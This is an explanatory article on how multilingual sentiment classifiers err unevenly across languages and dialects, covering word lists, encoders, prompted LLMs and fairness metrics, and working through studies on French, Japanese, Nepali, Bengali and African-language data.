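# Bias and Fairness of Multilingual Sentiment Models Across Language Communities

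## What sentiment models do and how they are trained

Sentiment analysis, a part of natural language processing (the handling of human language by computer), estimates how favourable or unfavourable a text is. A sentiment model returns a text's polarity, either as a label (positive, negative or neutral) or as a score, often between −1 and 1. Firms run customer reviews through such models, and websites use them to help moderate comments. Reviews and comments come in many languages, so developers now offer single models that handle dozens of languages. These models make more mistakes, or different mistakes, for some languages, dialects and groups of people than for others.

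Some texts are easy to classify. One French customer's entire product review, "superbe / pour des photos magnifiques" (superb, for magnificent photos), is positive throughout (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026, *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*). A Nepali sentence meaning "Nepal's politics is extremely disappointing" is just as plainly negative. It comes from *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026), a set of sentences from the tweets of Nepali politicians and journalists. The same set contains a much harder sentence, whose writer blames the prime minister for the deaths of girls who never got justice, says this made it impossible to send Children's Day wishes, and asks the prime minister to accept the wishes instead. Both annotators labelled it negative. NepBERTa, a language model trained on Nepali news, classified it as positive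 in all three training runs, which Baral and colleagues attribute to the words of greeting.

"Negative" is a coarse label for that tweet, which could be angry, grieving or contemptuous. Emotion classification is a related task that sorts texts by such feelings, and one text may have several labels. Results on one task do not always hold for the other. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) cites earlier work in which large language models nearly matched smaller specialised models on simple polarity but fell behind on finer labels. What follows is mainly about polarity.

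### Word lists

The simplest systems in use are lists of words with scores attached. One example is VADER, a free program for English social media text. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 candidate words, abbreviations and emoticons and had ten people rate each one from −4 to +4. They kept the roughly 7,500 items whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters did not differ too widely. "Good" scored 1.9, "great" 3.1, "horrible" −2.5 and the frowning emoticon −2.2.

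Five rules then adjust the scores. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a word, a modifier strengthens it ("extremely") or weakens it ("marginally"), and a negation among the three preceding words flips it. The fifth rule halves the scores of words before "but" and strengthens the scores of words after it by half. In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", "great" drops to 1.55 and "horrible" goes to −3.75. The total is −2.2, so the sentence counts as negative, which seems right.

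All of VADER's information about English comes from its raters, and Hutto and Gilbert accepted only people who scored at least 80% on a college-level English reading test. This is sensible quality control, but it also means that VADER's sentiment scores reflect the judgments of people comfortable with standard written English.

TextBlob, a Python library popular in teaching, is cruder. By default it uses a word list from an older library called Pattern, though TextBlob's *Advanced Usage* page also offers a small statistical classifier trained on film reviews. Moro, in *Counting Feeling*, traced the default list to a file of 2,918 English words that two researchers had scored largely by hand. Word order does not affect the score, so "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" both score −0.15. A sentence containing none of the listed words scores 0.0, the same as a neutral sentence.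 Text in a language that the list does not cover will therefore mostly come out as neutral, with no warning that the program recognised none of it.

A sentiment model based on a word list needs either a new list or a translator to cover another language. According to the *vader-multi* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the multilingual version of VADER detects the language and calls Google Translate. Its ability to handle Tamil or Hausa therefore depends on the translation system, and it cannot score any tone lost in translation.

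### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a smaller language model that turns a text into a vector, a long row of numbers that stands for its content. Developers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning), during which a small added layer learns which regions of the vector space go with which label. What the encoder has of a language comes from the unlabelled text. The labelled examples add the idea of polarity, and often surprisingly few will do. NepBERTa's pretraining covered about 0.8 billion words of Nepali news. With only 224 labelled sentences, Baral and colleagues got it to a macro-F1 of 0.833, and with the full 2,235 it reached 0.877. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages over the classes, so a model cannot do well by favouring the commonest label.)

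An encoder can also classify sentiment without training on sentiment labels. Rajiv and colleagues used one that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They paired each review with the statements "The sentiment is positive" and "The sentiment is negative" and chose whichever scored higher. This method misclassified 39 of 250 negative Japanese reviews. Nearly all of the 39 criticised the product indirectly or softened the complaint with praise, using openings such as "I liked it, but" or "The design is good, but". Rajiv and colleagues suggest that softened criticism gives the model little wording to match against the negative statement, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately.

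### Prompted large language models

A large language model (LLM) generates text, and it can also classify text when asked. Rajiv and colleagues used a one-line prompt to ask three commercial LLMs to label each review positive or negative and to "Respond with a single word only". This prompt is zero-shot because it contains no labelled examples. Adding a handful would make it few-shot. The LLMs correctly classified 82 to 85% of the Japanese reviews that the encoder had got wrong.

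An LLM learns a language from pretraining on web pages, books and other text, and from later tuning by its developer. LLMs differ from encoders partly in size and partly in openness. The makers of some encoders publish the amount of training text per language, but vendors of commercial LLMs rarely do, so an outsider who finds an LLM weak in a language usually cannot check how much text in that language the developer used.

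Neither LLMs nor fine-tuned encoders are consistently better. For Nepali, Baral and colleagues found that three commercial LLMs scored 0.882 to 0.896 on three-label classification with no training data, but their lead over NepBERTa was not statistically significant. On a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude Opus 5.5 beat every encoder by at least 0.10 because the encoders had few extreme examples to learn from. For Turkish, *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned Turkish encoders did best overall. For tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* that GPT-5, given a few examples, outperformed every other model, but its macro-F1 was only 62.2 out of 100.

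### Building one classifier for many languages

NepBERTa serves one language, but most publicly downloadable multilingual classifiers start from an encoder pretrained on many languages together. XLM-R is the usual template. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) filtered web text in 100 languages, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) from one shared vocabulary of 250,000, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in. The model received no translations and no marker for the language it was processing. It had to learn something about Bengali usage to fill in a missing Bengali token, and it used the same parameters for all 100 languages. *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol* (2026) describes the result as a largely shared representation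 space, which roughly means that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors whatever their language.

Some developers continue pretraining a model on the kind of text they care about. Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados (2021), in *XLM-T*, continued training XLM-R on 198 million tweets, which they deliberately did not filter by language.

Fine-tuning comes next, usually on English data, because most labelled data is in English. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, followed what they call the standard approach. They fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on about two million English reviews from Amazon's US site, together with the English part of a multilingual review collection. The customer's star rating, from one to five, served as the label, so nobody had to judge each review's polarity by hand.

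The last step is to run the finished classifier on other languages. It has been trained on Japanese text and English polarity labels, and the hope is that it can therefore predict polarity in Japanese. This is cross-lingual transfer, which uses training data from one language to build a model for another. It is called zero-shot when there are no labels in the target language and few-shot when there is a little labelled data. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues contrast both with monolingual transfer, where the pretraining and the labels all come from the target language. Pretraining without any sentiment labels gives poor results. In Setswana, Abdulmumin and colleagues gained 29 to 43 points of macro-F1 by fine-tuning.

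Barbieri and colleagues measured how well transfer works on tweets in eight languages, using the same number of labelled tweets for each. The figures below are F1 scores out of 100 for their tweet-trained encoder.

| Test language | Labels from the same language | Labels from English only | Labels from the seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 67.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| French | 68.2 | 59.2 | 50.0 |
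| German | 76.1 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| "Hindi" | 40.3 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| Italian | 70.9 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Portuguese | 76.0 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| Spanish | 68.5 | 66.0 | 66.2 |

Training on English labels alone gives a model much of the performance it would get from local labels. In six of the seven languages, a model with labels from the language itself still did better, by between one point (Arabic) and eleven (German and Italian). Adding more training languages did not always help, as the French row shows. In the "Hindi" row, English labels beat local ones by 15 points, but the local classifier was a weak baseline because it was trained on fewer than 2,000 tweets spread over three languages. The "Hindi" test set combines Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, and Tamil belongs to a different language family from the other two. These results date from 2021 and use small test sets of 870 tweets each, so they are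 better evidence of how transfer behaves than of how well current products perform.

### Where unevenness can enter

Training begins with pretraining on text. Conneau and colleagues tried to reduce the imbalance between languages by taking one snapshot of the web for English and twelve for every other language, but they still ended up with 300.8 GiB of English, 45.6 GiB of Danish and 8.4 GiB of Bengali. Danish has around six million speakers. According to Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Bengali has about 260 million native speakers and is the sixth most spoken native language.

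A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. The amount of data depends on how much people write online, which languages and scripts they use, and which languages publishers, encyclopaedias and research bodies choose to collect. Das and colleagues cite a comparison in which English, with a similar number of speakers to Bengali, was hundreds of times more visible in data catalogues, Wikipedia and publications on language resources. Low-resource is a relative term. Conneau and colleagues found that training an encoder usually takes at least a few hundred MiB of text. Bengali has well over that amount, while Assamese and Oromo, at 0.1 GiB each, fall short. But Bengali still has little text for its number of speakers, and its labelled data are even scarcer.

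Bengali also has several varieties, which are distinct forms of a language such as dialects, national standards and registers (styles tied to a kind of occasion). Its two main dialects are Bangal, spoken in Bangladesh, and Ghoti, spoken in the Indian state of West Bengal. Bangal speakers call water *pani*, while Ghoti speakers call it *jol*. Das and colleagues trace Ghoti's higher standing to the landlords and elites who spoke it when printing presses arrived. Written Bengali has an older formal register, Sadhu, and a modern one, Cholito. Web text is overwhelmingly modern (Lia and Roy Dipta 2026, *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*), so pretraining data labelled "Bengali" contains much more Cholito than Sadhu.

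Before any learning starts, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, and it can damage the text in the process. Baral and colleagues found that three Nepali encoders, loaded with default settings, delete many of the vowel signs from Nepali words.

Sentiment labels reflect the judgment of the people who assign them. In Baral and colleagues' study, two annotators followed the same instructions, but one labeled as neutral 47% of the sentences that the other labeled positive. They chose opposite polarities for only 2.4% of sentences. The line between neutral and positive therefore depends partly on the annotator, and a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's habits. Star ratings don't require annotators, but they reflect the customs of the customers who give them. A classifier fine-tuned on American reviews learns how Americans complain and is then applied to reviews by Japanese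 customers, whose customs may differ.

Finally, the test set can hide a gap between languages or create a false one. Baral and colleagues discarded 1,704 sentences whose polarity their annotators disagreed on, and they acknowledge that this raises their scores. Barbieri and colleagues' Arabic tweets discuss topics like iPhones and vegetarianism, while their Portuguese tweets are mostly about television shows, so a difference in score between the two languages is partly due to the difference in subject. For small languages, it can even be unclear which language a test covers. Language-identification software ranked another language first, usually the closely related Northern Sotho, for 30% of Abdulmumin and colleagues' Setswana tweets.

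Researchers look for three kinds of error. A model may be less accurate in one language or variety than in another. Its errors may be mostly in one direction, as when it labels polite Japanese complaints as positive. It may also score two otherwise identical sentences differently because one names a boy and the other a girl, or because only one mentions that a person is Korean.

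## How unequal misreading is measured

A model that sorts texts into positive and negative can mislabel a positive text as negative or a negative text as positive. Nearly every measure of unfairness between languages starts from counts of these two mistakes. Many studies report only an average score, from which readers can't recover the counts. The June 2026 study by Rajiv and colleagues reports the full counts for French and Japanese, so it is a convenient example.

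### Two languages and four models

The reviews came from a public collection that Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*. It contains reviews that customers posted on Amazon's sites in six countries between 2015 and 2019. Keung's team kept only verified purchases, dropped any review with a word that appeared in fewer than 20 other reviews, and then discarded reviews until each star rating made up 20% of the reviews in each language. Rajiv and colleagues counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, left out three-star reviews, and drew 250 positive and 250 negative reviews at random in each language. In February 2026 they classified all 1,000 with mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, and with three LLMs.

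| Language | Model | Positive reviews labelled negative (of 250) | Negative reviews labelled positive (of 250) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | mDeBERTa | 20 | 19 | 92.2% |
| French | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 96.4% |
| French | GPT-5.4 | 21 | 2 | 95.4% |
| French | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 2 | 96.8% |
| Japanese | mDeBERTa | 19 | 39 | 88.4% |
| Japanese | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 8 | 96.0% |
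| Japanese | GPT-5.4 | 14 | 6 | 96.0% |
| Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 96.2% |

Recall is the share of texts truly in a class that the model puts in that class. The encoder's recall on negative Japanese reviews is 211 out of 250, or 84.4%. The false positive rate is the share of texts outside a class that the model puts in it. For the positive class in Japanese, it is 39 out of 250, or 15.6%. These two figures always add up to 100% when there are only two labels, but they may not when there is also a neutral label, because the model can also label a negative text neutral.

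Polarity skew is a tendency to err in one direction. A simple way to measure it is to subtract recall on negatives from recall on positives. The encoder's skew is +8.0 points in Japanese and −0.4 in French. All three LLMs skew towards "negative" in French, by 4.8 to 7.6 points.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors lean in one direction, and macro-F1, the score that most benchmarks report, shows little more. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, each of which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's labels for a class that are right. For the encoder in Japanese, macro-F1 is 0.884, and it would also be 0.884 if the same 58 errors were split evenly, 29 in each direction. Macro-F1 is more useful for detecting a model that neglects the less common class. On a test set where 90% of texts are positive, a program that always answers "positive" has an accuracy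 of 90% but a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

### How much of a gap could be chance

With 250 reviews per class, a few reviews more or less can move a gap by a point or two. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two shares, r₁ and r₂, each measured on n texts, is

margin = 1.96 × √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/n )

For the encoder in Japanese, r₁ is 0.924, r₂ is 0.844 and n is 250, which gives a margin of about 5.6 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point skew therefore runs from 2.4 to 13.6 points. The skew is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 8 points.

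A chi-square test by Rajiv and colleagues gave a probability of 0.008 that a gap this large would arise by chance. They ran eight such tests, one for each model in each language. The strictest common correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The encoder's Japanese result would then narrowly miss the threshold, but the French results for the three LLMs would still pass.

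Their main claim is that the skew depends on the language, but for the LLMs the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4 has a significant skew of −7.6 points in French and a non-significant skew of −3.2 in Japanese, but this does not show that the two skews differ significantly. The difference between them is 4.4 points with a margin of error of 5.0, so it could be zero. The same holds for Claude and Gemini. All three models are more skewed in French, but they agreed with one another about 98% of the time on the same reviews, so their results are closer to one observation than to three. For the encoder, the difference between languages is 8.4 points with a margin of error of 7.3, which just excludes zero.

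### What the misclassified reviews had in common

Rajiv and colleagues then examined the errors by hand. Of the 14 to 21 positive French reviews that each LLM had labelled negative, 67 to 79% contained a word such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). These reviews typically came from satisfied customers who also mentioned a fault. Of the encoder's 39 Japanese errors, 97% involved softened criticism.

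These percentages are hard to interpret because Rajiv and colleagues coded only the errors. "Mais" is one of the most common words in French. If 70% of the correctly classified positive reviews also contain a marker word, the words don't explain the errors. Similarly, many of the 211 negative Japanese reviews that the encoder classified correctly may be just as polite as the ones it misclassified. Rajiv and colleagues also did the coding themselves, knowing which explanation they were looking for, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

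The French errors are also hard to interpret because star ratings are the study's only ground truth. If a customer gives four stars but writes mostly about a broken strap, a person reading only the text might also call the review negative. Some of the LLMs' "errors" may be of this kind, but it is impossible to tell how many without human labels.

Comparing one encoder with three LLMs also cannot show whether architecture matters. The encoder was not trained on sentiment labels, and the LLMs had far more training of every kind. An encoder fine-tuned on Japanese reviews might have no skew. The review collection has also been public since 2020, so the LLMs' pretraining data may include some of these reviews.

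### What skew does to totals

Most firms want to know what share of their reviews is positive and whether it is rising, rather than the polarity of any one review. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification*, point out that the best classifier does not always give the best estimate of that share. A classifier with 20 false positives and 20 false negatives gets the share exactly right because its errors cancel. One with 18 false positives and 20 false negatives makes fewer errors, but its count of positive reviews is off by two.

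In the French results, for example, the encoder made 39 errors and GPT-5.4 made 23. Yet the encoder labelled 249 of the 500 reviews positive, close to the true 250, while GPT-5.4 labelled only 231 positive.

To see what happens outside a balanced sample, let p be the true share of positive texts and q the share that the model reports. The reported positives come from two sources. Out of the truly positive texts, a share p of the whole, the model labels a fraction equal to its recall on positives. Out of the truly negative texts, a share 1 − p, it wrongly labels a fraction equal to one minus its recall on negatives. Added together:

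q = (recall on positives) × p + (1 − recall on negatives) × (1 − p)

For the encoder in Japanese at p = 0.5, this is 0.924 × 0.5 + 0.156 × 0.5 = 0.540. The next table gives q for three values of p.

| Model and language | True share 50% | True share 70% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, Japanese | 54.0% | 69.4% | 84.7% |
| mDeBERTa, French | 49.8% | 66.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, French | 47.2% | 65.8% | 84.3% |
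| GPT-5.4, French | 46.2% | 64.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, French | 47.6% | 66.3% | 85.0% |

Rajiv and colleagues write that a system using only LLMs for French would undercount positive sentiment by 5 to 8 percentage points, but the undercount on their own sample is 2.4 to 3.8 points. They seem to have treated the gap in recall, 4.8 to 7.6 points, as the error in the total. Their figure is about right when 90% of reviews are positive, in which case the three LLMs undercount by 5.0, 5.7 and 7.5 points.

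Reviews as customers post them are often that lopsided. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found most of them at the positive end of the scale, with few in the middle. The claim is therefore roughly right for product reviews, but it would be wrong for political tweets, where positive texts may well be in the minority.

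Rajiv and colleagues also warn that a firm relying on the encoder for Japanese would underestimate customer complaints. That is true at p = 0.5, but the encoder's two kinds of error cancel when about 67% of reviews are positive. Above that point, the encoder overestimates complaints despite its positive skew. At 90% positive, it would report 15.3% of reviews as negative when the true share is 10%. It would still miss about one real complaint in six, and only 55% of the reviews it flagged as complaints would be complaints.

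These calculations assume that recall stays the same when p changes. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the same formula and explains that this requires positive texts in use to resemble positive texts in the test, and likewise for negative texts. Amazon reviews without rare words or three-star ratings are somewhat tidier than the texts a firm receives, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its exact size. When recall is known, an analyst can also run the formula backwards to correct a total.

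### Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration

The simplest criterion for treating languages equally is demographic parity, which requires a model to report the same share of positive reviews in each language. This is a poor criterion for sentiment because customers' opinions can differ between languages. If a firm's French customers really are happier with a product than its Japanese customers, a perfect model would fail to meet it.

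In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two criteria that a perfect model always meets. Equalised odds requires the model's label to be independent of the group, given the true label. With two labels, this means the same recall on positives and the same false positive rate in every language. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires equal recall only on the class that Hardt and colleagues call "advantaged", such as people who would repay a loan.

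Equal opportunity compares recall on the class that matters most, but in sentiment analysis it is not obvious which class that is, and the choice can change the result. The encoder's recall on positive reviews is 92.0% in French and 92.4% in Japanese, so it nearly meets the criterion for that class. Its recall on negative reviews is 92.4% in French but only 84.4% in Japanese, so it fails for that class. It also fails equalised odds, which covers both classes. A seller whose ranking depends on praise would therefore judge the model differently from a customer waiting for a reply to a complaint.

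Many models attach a probability to each label. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the texts given a 90% chance of being positive are positive. As a fairness criterion, calibration must hold within each language separately, so that a score of 0.9 means the same in Japanese as in French. Predictive parity, the counterpart for labels without probabilities, requires a given label to be right equally often in every group.

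In general, no model can meet all of these conditions at once, because the base rate, the true share of positive texts, differs between communities. *Understanding the Impact of Culture in Assessing Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2023) reports that four- and five-star ratings made up more than 86% of English hotel ratings but only 67.6% of Arabic ones. Suppose the true shares of positive reviews are 86% and 67.6%, and a model has 92% recall on both classes in both languages. This model satisfies equalised odds exactly.

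Out of 1,000 English reviews, 140 are negative, and the model finds about 129 of them. It also mislabels 8% of the 860 positive reviews, about 69, as negative, so a "negative" label is right 65% of the time. Out of 1,000 Arabic reviews, 324 are negative. The model finds about 298 of them and mislabels about 54 positive ones, so a "negative" label is right 85% of the time. An employee who reads the flagged reviews will find a much higher share of false alarms in English, although the model's recall is the same in both languages.

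Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group's reviews that belong to the flagged class, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of the class that the model misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the hotel example, the flagged class is "negative", and p is 0.14 in English and 0.324 in Arabic. To raise the English PPV to 85% without missing more negative reviews, the model would have to mislabel only about 2.7% of positive English reviews, compared with 8% of positive Arabic ones.

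The equation came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a US defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true, since 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of white defendants did, which meant that a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

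Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a scoring method can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for truly positive members, and the same average score across groups for truly negative members. A method can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

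The second exception matters for interpreting benchmark results. Rajiv and colleagues built their test set with a base rate of exactly 50% in both languages. Balanced test sets are common and sensible for measuring recall, but they hide the conflict between fairness criteria, so a model that looks fair by every criterion on a balanced test can fail at least one on real reviews.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. For sentiment, the choice should probably depend on who is harmed by the errors. If the harm is that some customers' complaints go unanswered, recall on negatives should be equal. If staff act on each label, equal precision matters more. Neither is enough for published totals, since even a model with equalised odds distorts comparisons. For example, if the encoder had its French recall in both English and Arabic, the 18-point gap between the hotel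 ratings in those languages would shrink to about 16 points.

Every criterion so far also depends on the "true" label being correct. If that label is a star rating, and Arabic- and English-speaking guests have different rating customs, comparing error rates will not reveal the difference. Hardt and colleagues make the related, more general point that criteria based only on the predictions, the true labels and the group cannot distinguish cases that arise in different ways and might call for different judgments.

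### Measures that need no true label

One way around the problem is to compare a model's predictions for a text and its translation, which should have the same polarity. If the model gives them opposite labels, the pair is a polarity inversion. For Bengali and English, Lia and Roy Dipta scored each prediction from −1 to 1 and counted a pair as inverted when one score was above 0.1 and the other below −0.1. The threshold keeps tiny differences around zero from counting as inversions. The inversion rate is the share of pairs that are inverted.

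They also computed a directional bias, the average of the English score minus the Bengali score. A bias above zero means the model scores the English versions more favourably on average. A model can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. One of the four models they tested inverted 8.6% of the pairs but had a directional bias of only 0.002, because its shifts in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

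Inversion measures consistency, so it misses errors that a model makes in both languages, such as labeling a complaint positive in each. When an inversion occurs, it doesn't show which of the two labels is wrong, and the translator may have softened or sharpened the tone. Identity-swap tests, which change only the person or group named in a sentence, also don't use true labels, so they miss errors that a model makes in every version of the sentence.

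### Summarising many languages

A reader can compare scores for two languages directly but needs a summary to compare twenty. The most common summary is the largest gap, which is the best language's score minus the worst one's. Another is the worst-group score, the lowest score for any language. *Model and Evaluation* (2023) instead adds up how far each language's macro-F1 lies from the average over languages. This sum tends to grow as languages are added, so it is only suitable for comparing models on the same set of languages.

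The largest gap also tends to grow with the number of languages, even when the model is perfectly fair. If a model's true recall is 90% in each of ten languages and it is tested on 250 texts per language, each measured recall will be off by a point or two. Chance alone will then put the best and worst languages about 6 points apart on average.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the usual summaries of differences between groups all overstate those differences, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the excess is exactly the average sampling variance of the groups' scores, so an analyst can subtract it. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected summaries indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected variance did not.

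This is awkward for research on small languages, which usually have the smallest test sets. Leaving these languages out would make the measured gap more reliable, but it would also drop the communities the measurement is meant to protect, as Lum and colleagues note. Reporting an uncertainty interval for each language is better, though few benchmarks do so.

Test sets also differ in difficulty. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the difficulty of a test from the difficulty of a language. They fitted a statistical model to 1,364 published scores from 11 datasets covering various language tasks, and used it to estimate the score a typical language model would get in each language on each task. They divided each actual score by the expected one and measured how much the ratio varied across languages. Haitian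 Creole appeared in only one dataset, an easy one, so its raw average put it among the ten best-served languages, but it ranked 34th after the adjustment.

By this measure, GPT-4 scored better overall than two older fine-tuned models, mBERT and mT5-Base, but less evenly across languages. These scores date from 2023 or earlier and don't show how current models perform. The method can also hide unfairness because it bases the expected score on what existing models achieve. If they all do badly in a language, a new model that does just as badly will look fair.

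### Choosing between models

Anyone who picks one model for several languages has to choose, explicitly or not, how to summarize its scores across them. Here are three invented models, with their macro-F1 scores out of 100 in three languages.

| Model | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Average | Lowest | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 90 | 70 | 84 | 70 | 22 |
| B | 85 | 82 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 6 |
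| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

A has the best average score, B has the best worst-group score and C has the smallest gap between its best and worst languages. But C is worse than B in all three languages. Minimising the gap alone rewards levelling down, where scores become more equal because they fall, so the choice is between A and B.

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, found that researchers nearly always choose models by their average score and rarely defend doing so. They argue for the worst-group score, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities should be judged by how the worst-off fare. They also point out that an average gives each language a weight, and nobody knows what the right weights will be once the model is in use. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model with the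 best worst-group score is also the safest choice when the weights are unknown. In the table, A stops being the better choice once Language 3 supplies more than about 45% of the texts, if the other two split the rest equally.

Choosing a model by its average score can give a different result from choosing by its lowest score in any language, and this happens with real models. On a test of part-of-speech tagging, which marks words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE averaged 72.3, but XLM-R's lowest score in any language was 15.9 and MMTE's was 43.1. Choosing by the average gains 0.3 points but selects a model that barely works in one language. In another set of comparisons, the two rules picked the same model on seven of nine tasks. All of these models have since been replaced, but the two rules can still disagree.

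The worst-group rule can also mislead, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually lower than the true minimum and may belong to a language with a tiny or faulty test set. Choudhury and Deshpande therefore advise checking outliers before applying any rule. They also give each language equal weight, regardless of how many speakers it has. Under the worst-group rule, a small loss for a language with a few thousand speakers can outweigh a large gain for Bengali, and a firm with most of its customers in Bangladesh might reasonably object to this.

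## Accuracy compared across languages

To compare accuracy across languages, most researchers collect test texts separately in each one, so a model's Hausa score comes from tweets by Hausa speakers and its Igbo score from tweets by Igbo speakers. These texts are realistic, but one collection may be harder to classify than another. Other researchers translate a single set of texts into every language. This keeps the content the same, but speakers of the language might never have worded it the way the translator did.

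### Tweets in 14 African languages

*AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 110,000 labelled tweets in 14 African languages. Finding the tweets was difficult because Twitter's language filter recognised only one African language, Amharic. The team searched by place, but a search for Lagos returned tweets in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa, Pidgin and English, so they added lists of common words in each language. Where this produced too many neutral tweets, they searched for listed positive and negative words. For Algerian Arabic, native speakers supplied city names and everyday words instead, and the team deleted offensive tweets.

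These differences probably affect the scores, because a tweet collected for containing a listed positive word is likely to be easier to classify than one collected for mentioning Algiers.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet, and the team used the majority label or discarded the tweet if all three disagreed. For the three Ethiopian languages (Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo), two people labelled each tweet instead, and a more experienced third person decided the label. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.41 and 0.66 for every language with a reported figure except Oromo, where it was 0.20. The team had trouble finding Oromo annotators with computers and reliable internet access, and reported severe problems with the quality of the labels.

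Muhammad and colleagues then fine-tuned seven encoders separately on each of the 12 languages with enough tweets for training. The table shows the scores of AfroXLMR-large, a version of XLM-R with further pretraining on African languages, which had the best average. The last column gives the score of whichever encoder did best in that language. (Muhammad and colleagues call these scores accuracy in one place and F1 in another.)

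| Language | Training tweets | Kappa | AfroXLMR-large | Best of seven encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 14,173 | 0.66 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Igbo | 10,193 | 0.61 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Yorùbá | 8,523 | 0.65 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 3,064 | 0.50 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,303 | 0.43 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5,122 | 0.60 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Algerian Arabic | 1,652 | 0.41 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
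| Twi | 3,482 | 0.51 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Swahili | 1,811 | not given | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Amharic | 5,985 | 0.47 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 5,584 | 0.62 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Xitsonga | 805 | 0.50 | 47.3 | 53.8 |

The same encoder scored 33 points higher in Hausa than in Xitsonga. The Xitsonga test set has only 255 tweets and a margin of error of about 6 points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the language, because Hausa had nearly 18 times as many training tweets. The three languages with the most training data also have the three highest scores. Over all 12 languages, the rank correlation between training tweets and score is about 0.57, which could just about be due to chance with so few languages.

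Amharic and Moroccan Arabic each had more than 5,500 training tweets, yet both scored near the bottom. The Moroccan annotators agreed with one another more than most, so unclear labels are not an obvious explanation. Moroccans write Arabic on Twitter in both Arabic and Latin script, which may make it harder for an encoder, but Muhammad and colleagues did not test this.

The ranking of the languages also depends on the encoder. Kinyarwanda comes fifth with AfroXLMR-large but eleventh with XLM-R-large, which had no Kinyarwanda in its pretraining text. Using the best encoder for each language would cut the gap between Hausa and Xitsonga from 33 points to 27. A firm that uses one encoder for all languages would have a larger gap, and its size would depend on the encoder.

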